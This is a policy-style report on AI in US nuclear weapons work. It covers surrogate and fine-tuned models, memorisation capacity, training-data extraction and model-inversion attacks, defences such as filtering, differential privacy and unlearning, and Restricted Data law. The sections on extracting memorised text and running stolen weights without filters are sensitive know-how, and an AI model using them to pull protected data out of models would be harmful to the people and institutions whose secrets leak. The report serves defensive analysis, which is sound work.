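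At least one AI-driven model has passed a harder test, predicting an experimental result in advance. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, its researchers used the model to predict fusion ignition days before the laboratory first achieved it in 2022. The prediction covered only one shot, on a laser that had already produced years of measurements.

It matters directly to NNSA's plans whether a language model becomes more useful when a laboratory trains it on specialist documents. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues tested this at Los Alamos with engineers from the chip maker Nvidia, in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026). They trained an open model with 49 billion weights on about 1.3 million scientific documents and a million worked questions. They called the result Prospero and gave it 250 questions written by fusion scientists. Three other language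 models marked the answers.

Prospero scored about 40 out of 100, up from about 30 for the original model. But Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, scored 69 with no special training. Searching the literature raised the score of Google's Gemma 4 from 35 to about 49, a bigger gain than Prospero got from training, but made no clear difference for the stronger GPT-5.4.

The markers found critical physics errors in 58 to 71 per cent of the numerical answers, depending on the model. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, and Radha and colleagues point out that rankings like these go out of date quickly. They advise finding out what existing models and search can do before paying for a lot of extra training.

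This advice weakens the case for training a model on weapons data. A good commercial model with a search tool like Terrier may provide most of the benefit. It can also show which document an answer came from, which is hard to do when a model learned the information in training.

However, training should add more for weapons than for fusion, because commercial models have already been trained on published fusion research but not on classified weapons research. Radha and colleagues think it very likely that specialised training will matter for proprietary subjects. Published papers also leave out most failed experiments, which can be the most informative ones, while the laboratories' own records presumably include them. To find out whether training adds more than search does, NNSA would have to test a fine-tuned model against the same model without fine-tuning but with a search tool, on the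 same classified questions. It has published no such comparison.

### Aires Tide

NNSA's showpiece for AI-aided design is Aires Tide, an 11-foot cone with instruments that measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) announced it in June as the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis Mission.

Engineers used AI to design the vehicle's internal structure, decide where to put parts such as sensors, and help make the vehicle more resistant to heat and stress, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, said in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that his team connected an AI model to its existing simulation tools. An engineer could ask for a structure that would hold the payload in place without overheating,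 and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options.

NNSA says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia says the work took five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, instead of about two years, which is closer to five times faster. Neither has published the costs or schedules behind these comparisons, although Turner says his team has the data.

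It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI. A good part of it came from 3D printing, which let the team make the body as seven nested pieces, all at once, in less than a week. "If we had to do this with standard manufacturing, it would take us forever," Turner told SIGNAL Media. The five months also began in October, before President Trump launched the Genesis Mission.

In May 2026 the team made two test flights at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, dropping smaller versions of the vehicle from a balloon at about 32,000 feet. They recovered one of the two. The flights collected data on shock and vibration, and NNSA called both successful, but the conditions were much milder than those a warhead faces. Even without air resistance, an object dropped from that height could not go faster than about 440 metres per second, while a warhead from a long-range missile re-enters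 the atmosphere at several kilometres per second.

Aires Tide is good evidence that AI can speed up ordinary mechanical engineering, but weak evidence about warheads. The vehicle has no nuclear explosive, and its designers could check their work by building it, dropping it and reading the sensors. If a version failed, they could print another. Warhead designers cannot set off the finished product, so they have to certify it using evidence from simulations, partial experiments and old tests. The Aires Tide project did not test AI in that process. Sandia National Laboratories describes the vehicle as a concept demonstrator that is not for production.

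In *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA administrator Williams (2026) argues that the project matters most for its method, which he hopes will let the United States field new weapons quickly when a threat appears. He also concedes that thermonuclear warheads have "unforgiving engineering requirements" and take years to develop, and he expects no simple solution.

He also reports that the AI behind Aires Tide was a commercial model running on classified computers, with safeguards adjusted for national security work. No public account mentions training it on weapons data. From what is public, NNSA seems to have gotten its best-known AI result by giving an off-the-shelf model access to good simulation tools.

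### Forensics and detection

Models trained on weapons data might also help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy includes several such projects in its revised list of Genesis challenges, though they are still goals.

The most ambitious project concerns nuclear forensics, the work of tracing nuclear material or an exploded device to its source. If a bomb of unknown origin went off, scientists would use AI to analyse the debris in the field and infer the device's design. They would also use it to infer how seized uranium or plutonium had been processed. The department argues that a government is less likely to misuse its nuclear material, or let others do so, if it expects the United States to identify the source and retaliate.

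A second project would use AI to help emergency teams respond to nuclear threats by combining readings from radiation detectors with simulations and intelligence reports. The department hopes to cut the time between detection and response from days to hours. A third would use AI to search satellite images, environmental measurements and other data for signs of secret weapons programmes. The department expects this search to get harder as more countries build civilian nuclear power plants, because legitimate activity can look much like the early stages of a weapons programme.

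These projects need different amounts of weapons data. To find a hidden enrichment plant, analysts need to know about the production of nuclear material, but they can do much of the work without knowing how an American warhead behaves. Reconstructing an exploded device takes more weapons data, because the model has to connect designs with the debris they leave behind. Simulations of many different weapons would be the obvious training data. The model would also need to cover crude or foreign designs that the United States has never built, which would make its weights unusually sensitive.

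Working backwards is also difficult because different causes can have similar effects. In fusion, many different laser pulses can produce nearly the same result, so Luna Gutierrez and colleagues designed most of their models to output several possible answers. Different bombs may likewise leave similar debris. A forensic model that assigned high confidence to a single design could be dangerous if a president were deciding whether to retaliate.

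According to the Department of Energy, NNSA also tests commercial AI models for nuclear risk on behalf of the whole government. The testers need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer, but human experts or a search tool can supply it, so the work does not require training a model on classified data. Forensics is therefore the main nonproliferation reason to train one.

### What faster simulation cannot fix

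A surrogate is reliable only near the runs that trained it. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues measured how much each of their proposed pulses differed from the closest one in the training set, and found that errors tended to grow with the difference. The correlation was modest, at 0.35, where 1 would be perfect. But their proposals were on average no more unusual than the held-back examples, so the modest correlation is reassuring only about designs that resemble familiar ones.

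Searching for the best design makes the problem worse. If a surrogate badly overrates one design in a thousand, a search through a million designs will include about a thousand of these, and their inflated scores will make them rank near the top. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues warn that a design model can exploit a surrogate's errors in this way.

The usual remedy is to run the slow code on the surrogate's best candidates, as they did with their 60 improved pulses. This catches the surrogate's mistakes but not the code's, and a weapons code is dependable only near designs the country has tested. NNSA wants to use AI to explore new designs faster, but the method is least trustworthy for these because a new warhead design can take both the surrogate and the code beyond what they can reliably predict.

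More real tests would help, but the weapons laboratories, unlike fusion scientists, cannot fire another shot without ending the halt on explosive testing. They have known about this problem for years. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set up a project called Vidya in 2019 to develop machine learning for design and stockpile decisions. The laboratory says the project's aims include learning from sparse data and making models that people can validate and explain. Ahrens and colleagues listed the same needs in 2023.

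Finally, designing a warhead faster does not speed up its manufacture. If a new warhead takes ten years and design accounts for three of them (an invented split), instant design would still leave NNSA with seven years of manufacturing and testing, including the wait for plutonium cores, castings and forgings.

AI may also help with manufacturing. The Department of Energy hopes it will cut the time needed to develop new ways to purify plutonium from months to days. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes a camera system the lab has built to inspect 3D-printed parts layer by layer as the printer makes them. The system has worked on a full-sized component too big for an ordinary CT scan. NNSA could train a tool like this on pictures of parts, without using nuclear test records.

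## What design knowledge would the weights hold?

How much a thief would learn from a copied model depends on the kind of model. A surrogate captures how a weapon's design affects its simulated behaviour, but only for designs like those the laboratory simulated. A fine-tuned language model may hold facts, passages and some of the engineering judgement from the documents it was trained on. The weights of an agent connected to weapons codes and archives may hold very little, because the secrets can stay in the files it reads.

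### A surrogate model

Suppose a rival stole the bumper surrogate that the car maker in the previous section trained on 1,000 crash simulations. The rival could compare a million bumpers in under three hours and learn which changes matter. But it would not have the crash code, the equations inside it, or the engineers' reasons for varying some features and not others. If the rival tried a kind of bumper that the engineers never simulated, the surrogate would still produce a prediction, but it would probably be a bad one and would usually come without any warning.

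The same goes for a surrogate of a whole warhead simulation. Its weights would not include the source code or the tables of materials data. Its answers would reflect both, though, along with part of the calibration against real tests. The list of inputs and their ranges would also show which features the designers thought worth varying. (Much of this labelling is in the matching software. Without it, the weights are columns of numbers with no names or units.)

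Researchers often test a model for leaks by trying to extract particular training records from it. A surrogate could pass that test and still reveal a great deal, because the relation it approximates is itself secret, and a more accurate surrogate reveals more of it.

The training records may be at risk too. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, warn that an adversary can reverse-engineer sensitive training data from military machine-learning models, and that few people have studied how to measure the risk. NNSA's laboratories have known of the general problem for years. In *Machine Learning is a Leaky Black Box*, a Sandia talk at Los Alamos, Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta (2019) listed several ways for training data to escape, including through a model's parameters and through inadvertent memorisation. But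 the theft of a surrogate would matter more than the recovery of a few simulation runs it was trained on, because the thief could use the surrogate to produce as many approximate runs as they wanted.

### How much a language model can store

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Good predictions also let a computer compress text, and this gives researchers a way to measure memorisation. If a passage *x* comes from a source that produces it with probability *Q*(*x*), a computer with no stored information about the passage needs about −log₂ *Q*(*x*) bits to encode it. If the trained model can encode it in ℓ(*x*) bits, the number of memorised bits is

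*m*(*x*) = −log₂ *Q*(*x*) − ℓ(*x*)

or zero if the result is negative.

With ordinary text, it is hard to separate what a model has stored from what it can guess. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored information about them. As they added more data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using twice as many digits for each weight raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83.

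For a model with 7 billion weights, the capacity is therefore

7 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 25.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 3.15 gigabytes.

Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, and treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight in a different set-up, where models had to memorise random labels. Across these figures, a 7-billion-weight model could store between 0.7 and 3.5 gigabytes.

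Three gigabytes of plain text is about a million pages. That is the limit for everything the model stores, and a general model has already used much of it on language and general knowledge. Morris and colleagues also found that on real text, models memorise until they are full and then begin to replace details with general patterns. The classified library at Los Alamos has tens of millions of documents, films and other items, so a model of this size could not contain a copy of it. Even if all 3.15 gigabytes went to the two million documents that Terrier searches, the model could store only about 1,600 characters per document, or half a page.

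The storage limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model devotes more capacity to some data than to others, and some secrets are more valuable than others. A summary of why one design worked and another failed might fill only a few pages. Larger models can also store more. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model ten times the size could hold more than 31 gigabytes.

Engineers often fine-tune a model with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, that can be saved as a separate file. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much adapters can store by training them on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 when all the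 weights of the same small model were retrained.

From this, Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-weight model, with about 40 million weights of its own, can hold at least 10 megabytes. That is roughly 3,000 pages of plain text, and the adapter file is much easier to copy than the full model. A thief would also need the original model, but anyone can download it if it is open, like the model behind Prospero.

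### What researchers have got back out

Information stored in a model's weights is not always recoverable. The best-known test of how much can be recovered used novels. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) examined 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They measured how likely each model was to continue a passage with the book's exact words, and counted the passage as recovered if the probability was at least 1 in 1,000.

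Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, was an exception. It had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of the first Harry Potter book. Given only the opening words, it produced a copy of the whole Harry Potter book that scored 0.992 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Its recovery rate on a random sample of passages from the book collection in its training data was only about 0.6 per cent, which gave no sign of this memorisation. Cooper and colleagues could recover less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel.

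A laboratory that tested its model on a random sample of documents could make the same mistake. It might find almost no memorisation and miss the one report that the model can reproduce in full.

Model size greatly affects how much training text can be extracted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that the extracted share of *The Great Gatsby* rose from 1.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights to 20.9 per cent for one with 70 billion from the same family. Tests that count only exact matches miss passages that differ from the original by a word or so.

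Repetition matters at least as much. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more scientific study of training, concludes that most text leaves no detectable trace and that word-for-word memorisation takes substantial repetition. Popular novels are repeated that much because people quote and copy them online.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition in fine-tuning. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small models, with each item appearing between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text just before an address or number and checked whether it filled in the rest. One model recovered 16 per cent of the items that appeared five times, 64 per cent of those that appeared ten times and 95 per cent of those that appeared twenty times. Another recovered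 almost none of the items that appeared ten times, but 62 per cent of those that appeared fifty times.

Nobody has published a test like this on weapons documents. The results from Noor and colleagues suggest that a number in a single memo would probably not be recoverable. But a warhead in service for decades has generated many reports, and its most important properties probably recur in hundreds of them. A model would then be most likely to hold the facts that designers repeated most often. This is uncertain, because Noor and colleagues repeated exact copies, while engineers state the same fact in different words.

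These experiments also leave out the engineering judgement that a model may pick up. Morris and colleagues distinguish memorisation of particular data from generalisation, learning the patterns behind them. Generalisation is harmless to a hospital protecting its patients' records but not to a weapons laboratory, because a general rule can be as secret as any document. Such rules might cover which changes to a design are safe, or which simulation results an experienced designer would distrust. NNSA's planned assistant was meant to pass on this sort of knowledge, and a model able to teach it to new recruits could also teach it to someone who stole the model.

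### An agent connected to codes and archives

In the fusion work by Shachar and colleagues, the agents ran the simulation code as a separate program. A thief who copied only an agent's weights would get a model that is good at running simulations, but not the code itself. If the weights came from a vendor, the theft would hurt the vendor more than the weapons programme.

A thief who copied the whole system would get the code, the input files, the archive and a program that can use them together. That would be worse than losing any of the models discussed so far. The risk from an agent therefore depends most on whether the weights and the files are kept in the same place, and on who can access both.

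The weights may not stay free of secrets, however. A laboratory will want its agents to improve, and the obvious way is to train them on records of past work. Tan and colleagues found that how much secret information a model stores depends heavily on the training method. They hid secret codes in a small model's training data and compared two methods. The model stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit codes and 60 per cent of that in eight-digit codes when it learned by imitating written answers. It stored none when it learned by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer, because it almost never guessed a code correctly and so was almost never rewarded.

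This suggests that reward-based training is safer for an agent, but such training did store answers that the model already gave often. An agent that repeatedly uses a design value from a connected file would be giving that answer often, so training might fix the value in the weights. Tan and colleagues did not test this case. Their model had half a billion weights and their tasks were artificial, so laboratories have reason to run the experiment themselves before relying on the result.

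### How a stolen model compares with a stolen code or archive

A spy could already steal a weapons code or a set of documents. The table compares these older targets with the new ones.

| What the thief copies | What it contains | What it lacks | How the thief could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | Approximate results for designs within its range | Source code, physics, reasons for design choices | Against another simulation or a test |
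| Fine-tuned language model | Some facts and passages, some general rules | Most of the documents, and a reliable record of sources | With difficulty, since true and false answers look alike |
| Agent's weights alone | Skill in running codes, perhaps a few secrets from training | The connected codes and files | As for a language model |
| Weapons code with its input files | Physics, numerical methods and particular designs | Much of the reasoning behind them | By reading it and running problems with known answers |
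| Document archive | Complete reports, drawings and test results | Working software and unwritten skills | By comparing documents with each other |

The models' main advantage is ease of use. Running a weapons code takes specialists, and reading a large archive takes years. A language model answers questions in plain language and can combine points from a set of reports that no single person has read in full. A surrogate model gives results almost at once.

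For nearly everything else, the code or the documents would be more useful to the thief than the model. The model is incomplete in places the thief cannot identify, and it may also be wrong. Even on published fusion science, the language models that Radha and colleagues tested made critical physics errors in more than half of their numerical answers.

*How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) points out that when a task needs exact recall, as with a password, a single wrong token can make the whole answer useless. The same is true of a dimension or a material specification. Cooper and colleagues could check the Harry Potter text they recovered from a model because they owned the book. They note that someone without it could not tell which of the model's many attempts was the real text. The lead-in text they supplied also came from the book. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the share they could recover rose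 from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent when they supplied a longer lead-in. A thief would seldom have genuine text to use as a lead-in.

Asking a model the same question many times would not show whether its answer is right, because it can repeat the same mistake. Thieves with their own codes or test results would be best able to catch errors, but they would have the least to learn from a stolen model. A model would be more useful to a thief who had also stolen the code or some of the documents, because the model and the stolen material could help to explain or check each other.

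### A model that never had the secrets

Everything so far assumes that the laboratory trained the model on secrets. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute and two co-authors argue in *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) that AI systems are made of familiar software and hardware, and that only what they learn is unique. In their view, a model is primarily a representation of its training data and cannot solve tasks that lie outside them. It follows that a model never given nuclear secrets has none to reveal. They therefore regard the fear that commercial models will help people build nuclear weapons as hypothetical, and think it distracts from military uses of AI that are already killing people.

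The claim about tasks outside the training data is too strong for the models of 2026, which can work out results that nobody had written down. A capable model can also assemble a good deal of weapons physics from public sources. But a narrower version of the argument still holds. Theory alone does not predict a weapon's behaviour well enough, so the weapons codes must be calibrated against test data, and a model cannot deduce what an instrument recorded during a particular test in Nevada.

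Siva Rajamanickam, who led the Chandler project, told Sandia Lab News that commercial models "often fall short" on questions relevant to NNSA's mission because they lack access to the specialised data. He was talking about the models' usefulness, but his comment is also evidence that, for now, they contain little secret information.

NNSA plans to close this gap. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* describes a project to build large models tailored to nuclear deterrence work at all three laboratories. The project aims to shorten modernisation programmes that now take more than a decade. NNSA's request for information also suggests that the agency is interested in training models on its own data. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the next major goal for the developers of Prospero, the fusion model, is also to feed it data from real experiments.

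If a model represents its training data, as Khlaaf argues, then a model trained on secret weapons data is a partial copy of those data, and NNSA should protect it as one. Khlaaf and colleagues add that adversaries can extract training data by observing a model's answers, without access to the weights. Securing the weights would then not be enough, because anyone who can query the model could leak the data. Training a copy of a vendor's model inside a classified network adds no weapons data to the version the company sells to the public, as long as neither the copy nor its outputs go back to the company.

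### Keeping secrets out of the weights

The surest protection is to leave the data out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. The strictest version of the filter removed 8 or 9 per cent of all documents. The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed subject and as well as unfiltered models on others. This remained true through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

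For NNSA, the drawback is that it would leave out the very data it wants the model to learn from. Leaving out only some of the data could still help. A laboratory could train a language model on materials science and engineering reports but exclude anything that describes a complete design. It could also build surrogate models of individual physical processes instead of a whole warhead. Classification markings would make the data easier to sort than it was in biology, although a model might still combine several harmless-looking documents into something sensitive.

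Another remedy is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the weights and adds random noise to hide what effect remains. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, and let *M* be the training method. For every set *S* of possible trained models, the method must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

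where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can tell from the finished model whether the record was in the training data.

Google used this method to train a model with a billion weights. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε as no more than 2, counting each stretch of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words, as a "record". Google found no memorisation in about a million samples of the training text. But the model scored 11 on a test of factual recall, while a comparable model without the protection scored 40. In a shorter account for general readers, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) judged the model about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

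They also explain that the model essentially does not hold a fact that appears in only one stretch of text, but generally does hold one that appears in many. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, confirmed this by testing about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in a large public collection of text. Google's protected model reproduced 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for an unprotected model trained by a similar recipe. This limit matters most for weapons data because an important fact about a warhead is likely to appear in a great many records, whereas the personal details that differential privacy protects usually appear in only a few.

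Noor and colleagues got a better result in fine-tuning. With ε set to 5, they recovered none of their planted items in 9,600 attempts, even after 50 repetitions. They caution that stronger attacks might still succeed. The protection also lowered one model's accuracy from 79 per cent to 47 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that protected models also make more false statements. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too new for its original training. They then asked it to write about those topics and checked each claim against the real article. Without protection, 37.7 per cent of its claims were correct, compared with 33.8 per cent with ε at 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε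 at 8. The last figure is slightly below the 32.9 per cent for the model before fine-tuning, so at the stricter setting fine-tuning had taught it almost nothing about these topics.

Weapons designers would be better off with no assistant than with one that invents facts. The Department of Energy has written that its machine learning must work with sparse data and probably meet much stricter accuracy requirements than in industry. Differential privacy is a poor fit for these conditions because it works best with plenty of data and some tolerance for error.

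A third approach, unlearning, is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. NNSA might want it if somebody put the wrong files into a training set. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes, however, that without reliable tests it is hard to tell whether a model has forgotten something or would still reveal it under attack.

Researchers often check whether a model has forgotten material by training it on that material again and seeing how fast the knowledge returns. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that the knowledge returns rapidly after several standard unlearning methods. Its own method slows the return more than those do, but not as much as training a new model without the material. *BLADE* (2026) describes a newer method that does very well on ordinary tests of forgetting, but its results also worsen when researchers retrain the model on the removed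 text. This test is stricter than necessary for judging the risk from theft, because a thief who already had the removed documents would have little need for the model.

More worryingly, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that training on harmless material can bring removed knowledge back. But knowledge removed with the method in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) did not return when researchers trained the models further on harmless data. The question is open, and for material as sensitive as a weapon design, NNSA would be wiser to discard the model and train a new one. Unlearning also does not affect copies of the model that someone took earlier.

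The remaining option is to have the model look up secret documents instead of training on them, as in Terrier. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question. They saw this as a weakness, because leaving data out of training does not stop a user who can find it elsewhere. For NNSA it is an advantage, because it suggests that a model can make good use of secret documents without having been trained on them.

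Lookup is worse at using patterns spread across thousands of reports, since a model can read only some of them at once. The archive also remains as tempting a target as before. Lookup does not help with surrogates at all, because the only way to look up what a surrogate would predict is to run the slow code, which the laboratory built the surrogate to avoid.

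## Are the weights themselves legally secret?

If a model's weights contain design information from classified records, US law almost certainly makes the weights secret too. The law is much less clear about a commercial model that derives similar information without having been trained on classified records. No court seems to have ruled on either case, and the Department of Energy appears to have published no guidance on when weights count as classified.

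### Restricted Data and "born secret"

Congress made nuclear weapons information secret by law in 1946 and kept it so in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Most other government secrets are secret because an official decided that the information needed protection. The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has formally removed from the category.

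The definition does not depend on who produced the data. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it exists, even if someone works it out from public sources. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used such sources to design an atomic bomb on paper. The government classified his work, according to *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson's Princeton analysis of how the Act applies to AI.

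The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it or to give another country an advantage. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to do so.

The doctrine is less automatic than its name suggests. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a federal rule, officials presume that new information within the definition is secret until the department's classification director decides. The director cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. If private parties produce the information without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify it. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce the decision publicly. The rule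 leaves some doubt about whether the information is secret before then.

### United States v. Progressive

In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and written an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors asked the department to check its accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

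In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal district judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction that barred a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb until the court reached a final decision. The magazine argued that the information was already public. Warren found that some central concepts were not, and that it had taken skill to select and combine the relevant facts. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a bomb also requires large industries and many experts.

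Warren then weighed the harm of wrongly silencing the magazine against the harm of wrongly letting it publish. A later court could repair the damage to press freedom, but it could not undo a nuclear war that publication might have helped to bring about.

A second 1979 opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* records that the magazine later asked the judge to lift the injunction because the key concepts were already public. The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* reports that the ban ended after other newspapers published the information and the government gave up. *The Progressive* ran the article that November.

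The case settled little, because one trial judge decided that the government was likely to win, no higher court ruled on the question, and other judges do not have to follow him. Later cases have not settled it either. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that officials often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence could expose more secrets. When the government arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for giving Israel about 150 documents, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, it charged him with espionage but not with violating the Atomic Energy Act, which he had also plainly broken.

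An injunction is of little use once somebody else has published the secret, and a file of model weights is as easy to repost as a magazine article.

### Weights trained on Restricted Data

The 2018 rule defines classified matter as "anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information". A file of weights is in electronic form, so it counts as classified matter if it contains or reveals classified information.

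The weights of a surrogate model for a whole warhead simulation almost certainly contain Restricted Data. The Department of Energy presumes that detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data, even for retired weapons, and the surrogate is built to predict how such a design would behave. A surrogate for a piece of general physics might contain nothing secret, because the department presumes that basic science is unclassified. The weights of a fine-tuned language model contain Restricted Data if even one secret can be recovered from them.

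Zhang and Henderson suggest that weights might be born secret if people can retrieve nuclear information from them. If a developer can stop the model from revealing that information, for example by filtering its answers, they suggest that perhaps only the outputs would be secret. This may be sensible for a commercial service, but it does not work for stolen weights, because a thief can run them without the filter. It also fits the rule poorly, since a classified document stays classified when it is locked in a safe.

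They also suggest that only the weights attributable to the nuclear information may be secret. Nobody can yet reliably identify those weights in a large model, so NNSA would have to protect the whole file.

### Reviewing billions of numbers

Normally a trained reviewer compares a document with a guide that lists which facts are secret. If the document is going to the public, authorised officials can cut out the secret passages. Neither step works on weights, because they are numbers that a reviewer can't understand by reading, and they contain no passages to cut. Reading a model with 7 billion weights at one number per second would also take about 220 years.

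A laboratory could instead question the model and review its answers, but the experiments on memorised novels showed that finding no secrets this way is weak evidence that the model contains none.

The alternative is to classify the model at the same level as the most sensitive record in its training data. This takes little effort and is usually cautious, but one classified memo would make a model secret even if the rest of its training data were thousands of harmless welding reports. The label could last a long time, since Restricted Data stays secret until an authorised official declassifies it.

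Even a correct label would not settle who may use the model. The Pentagon also plans to train models on classified data, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared by a whole department could give people information they are not cleared to see. At NNSA, a designer cleared for one project might get answers drawn from another project's data.

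The 2018 rule also lets laboratories postpone the formal review by treating material as a working paper, though they must protect it at the highest level it might need until it is reviewed. The review becomes due when the material leaves the group that made it, goes into permanent files, or has gone 180 days without a change. A team that retrained its model every few months could keep restarting the 180-day period, so the weights would stay protected but might never get a formal review.

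### Classification by compilation

Labelling a model by its most sensitive training record can also make the label too low, because facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive in combination. For example, one document might give the amount of food loaded onto a submarine and another the size of its crew. Together they suggest how long the submarine will be at sea.

The 2018 rule covers two versions of this problem. Classification by association applies when a few facts, combined in a specific way, form a classified statement, as in the submarine example. Classification by compilation applies when many items, often similar, become sensitive because of their selection, arrangement or completeness. A reviewer can classify a compilation if a guide covers it. Otherwise, the classification director decides.

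A language model trained on a million unclassified reports could raise both problems, because it might contain a nearly complete collection on one subject and could connect facts that no reader had seen together. In the *Progressive* case, the government similarly argued that the danger lay in disclosing certain concepts together for the first time.

The rule never allows the parts of a compilation to be marked separately, so the whole file is classified. This works for weights because nobody can divide them into secret and harmless parts. But someone first has to notice that a model built entirely from unclassified material needs a review.

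### What a model writes

A model's answer that restates Restricted Data is also Restricted Data, even if it paraphrases the original. Under the 2018 rule, marked output from a classified computer needs a review unless it is already a reviewed final product or a properly marked working paper. Anyone who wants to publish output that may be restricted must first send it to the Department of Energy.

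Reviewers would probably keep many of a model's wrong answers secret too, because if officials released a figure about a warhead on the grounds that it was false, readers would learn that it was false. A model can also write far faster than trained reviewers can read, so laboratories have a strong reason to mark almost all of its output as working papers.

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that existing data markings and security controls apply to prompts, outputs and anything used to train a model. If a model unexpectedly produces controlled data, staff must follow the usual procedures for a spill. But the policy does not explain how to mark the weights. It also excludes research and AI that forms part of a national security system, so it probably does not apply to most of NNSA's weapons models.

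The Information Security Oversight Office, or ISOO (2026), which oversees how federal agencies handle classified information, issued a notice on AI in March. It bars staff from entering secrets into AI systems connected to the internet or to networks not approved for those secrets. It also distinguishes systems that keep learning from their users from those that stay fixed until an administrator changes them. That distinction could matter a great deal for weights, but the notice does not discuss weights or mention Restricted Data. The Department of Energy may have more specific guidance that is itself classified.

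### A model that works it out for itself

The born-secret doctrine, already controversial when it applied to a student and a magazine writer, could now apply to any company with a capable enough model. Zhang and Henderson think there is a "high chance" that the law would treat a model's answer as a communication of Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it from public sources. They expect the risk to grow as models approach the ability of an undergraduate physicist like Phillips, and the best models of 2026 are well past that level.

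The Act applies to people and organisations, so the government would have to act against the developer or the user, not the model. It would probably first need the Secretary's written decision that the information was secret. For a conviction, it would also have to prove that the defendant intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe the information would be used to do so.

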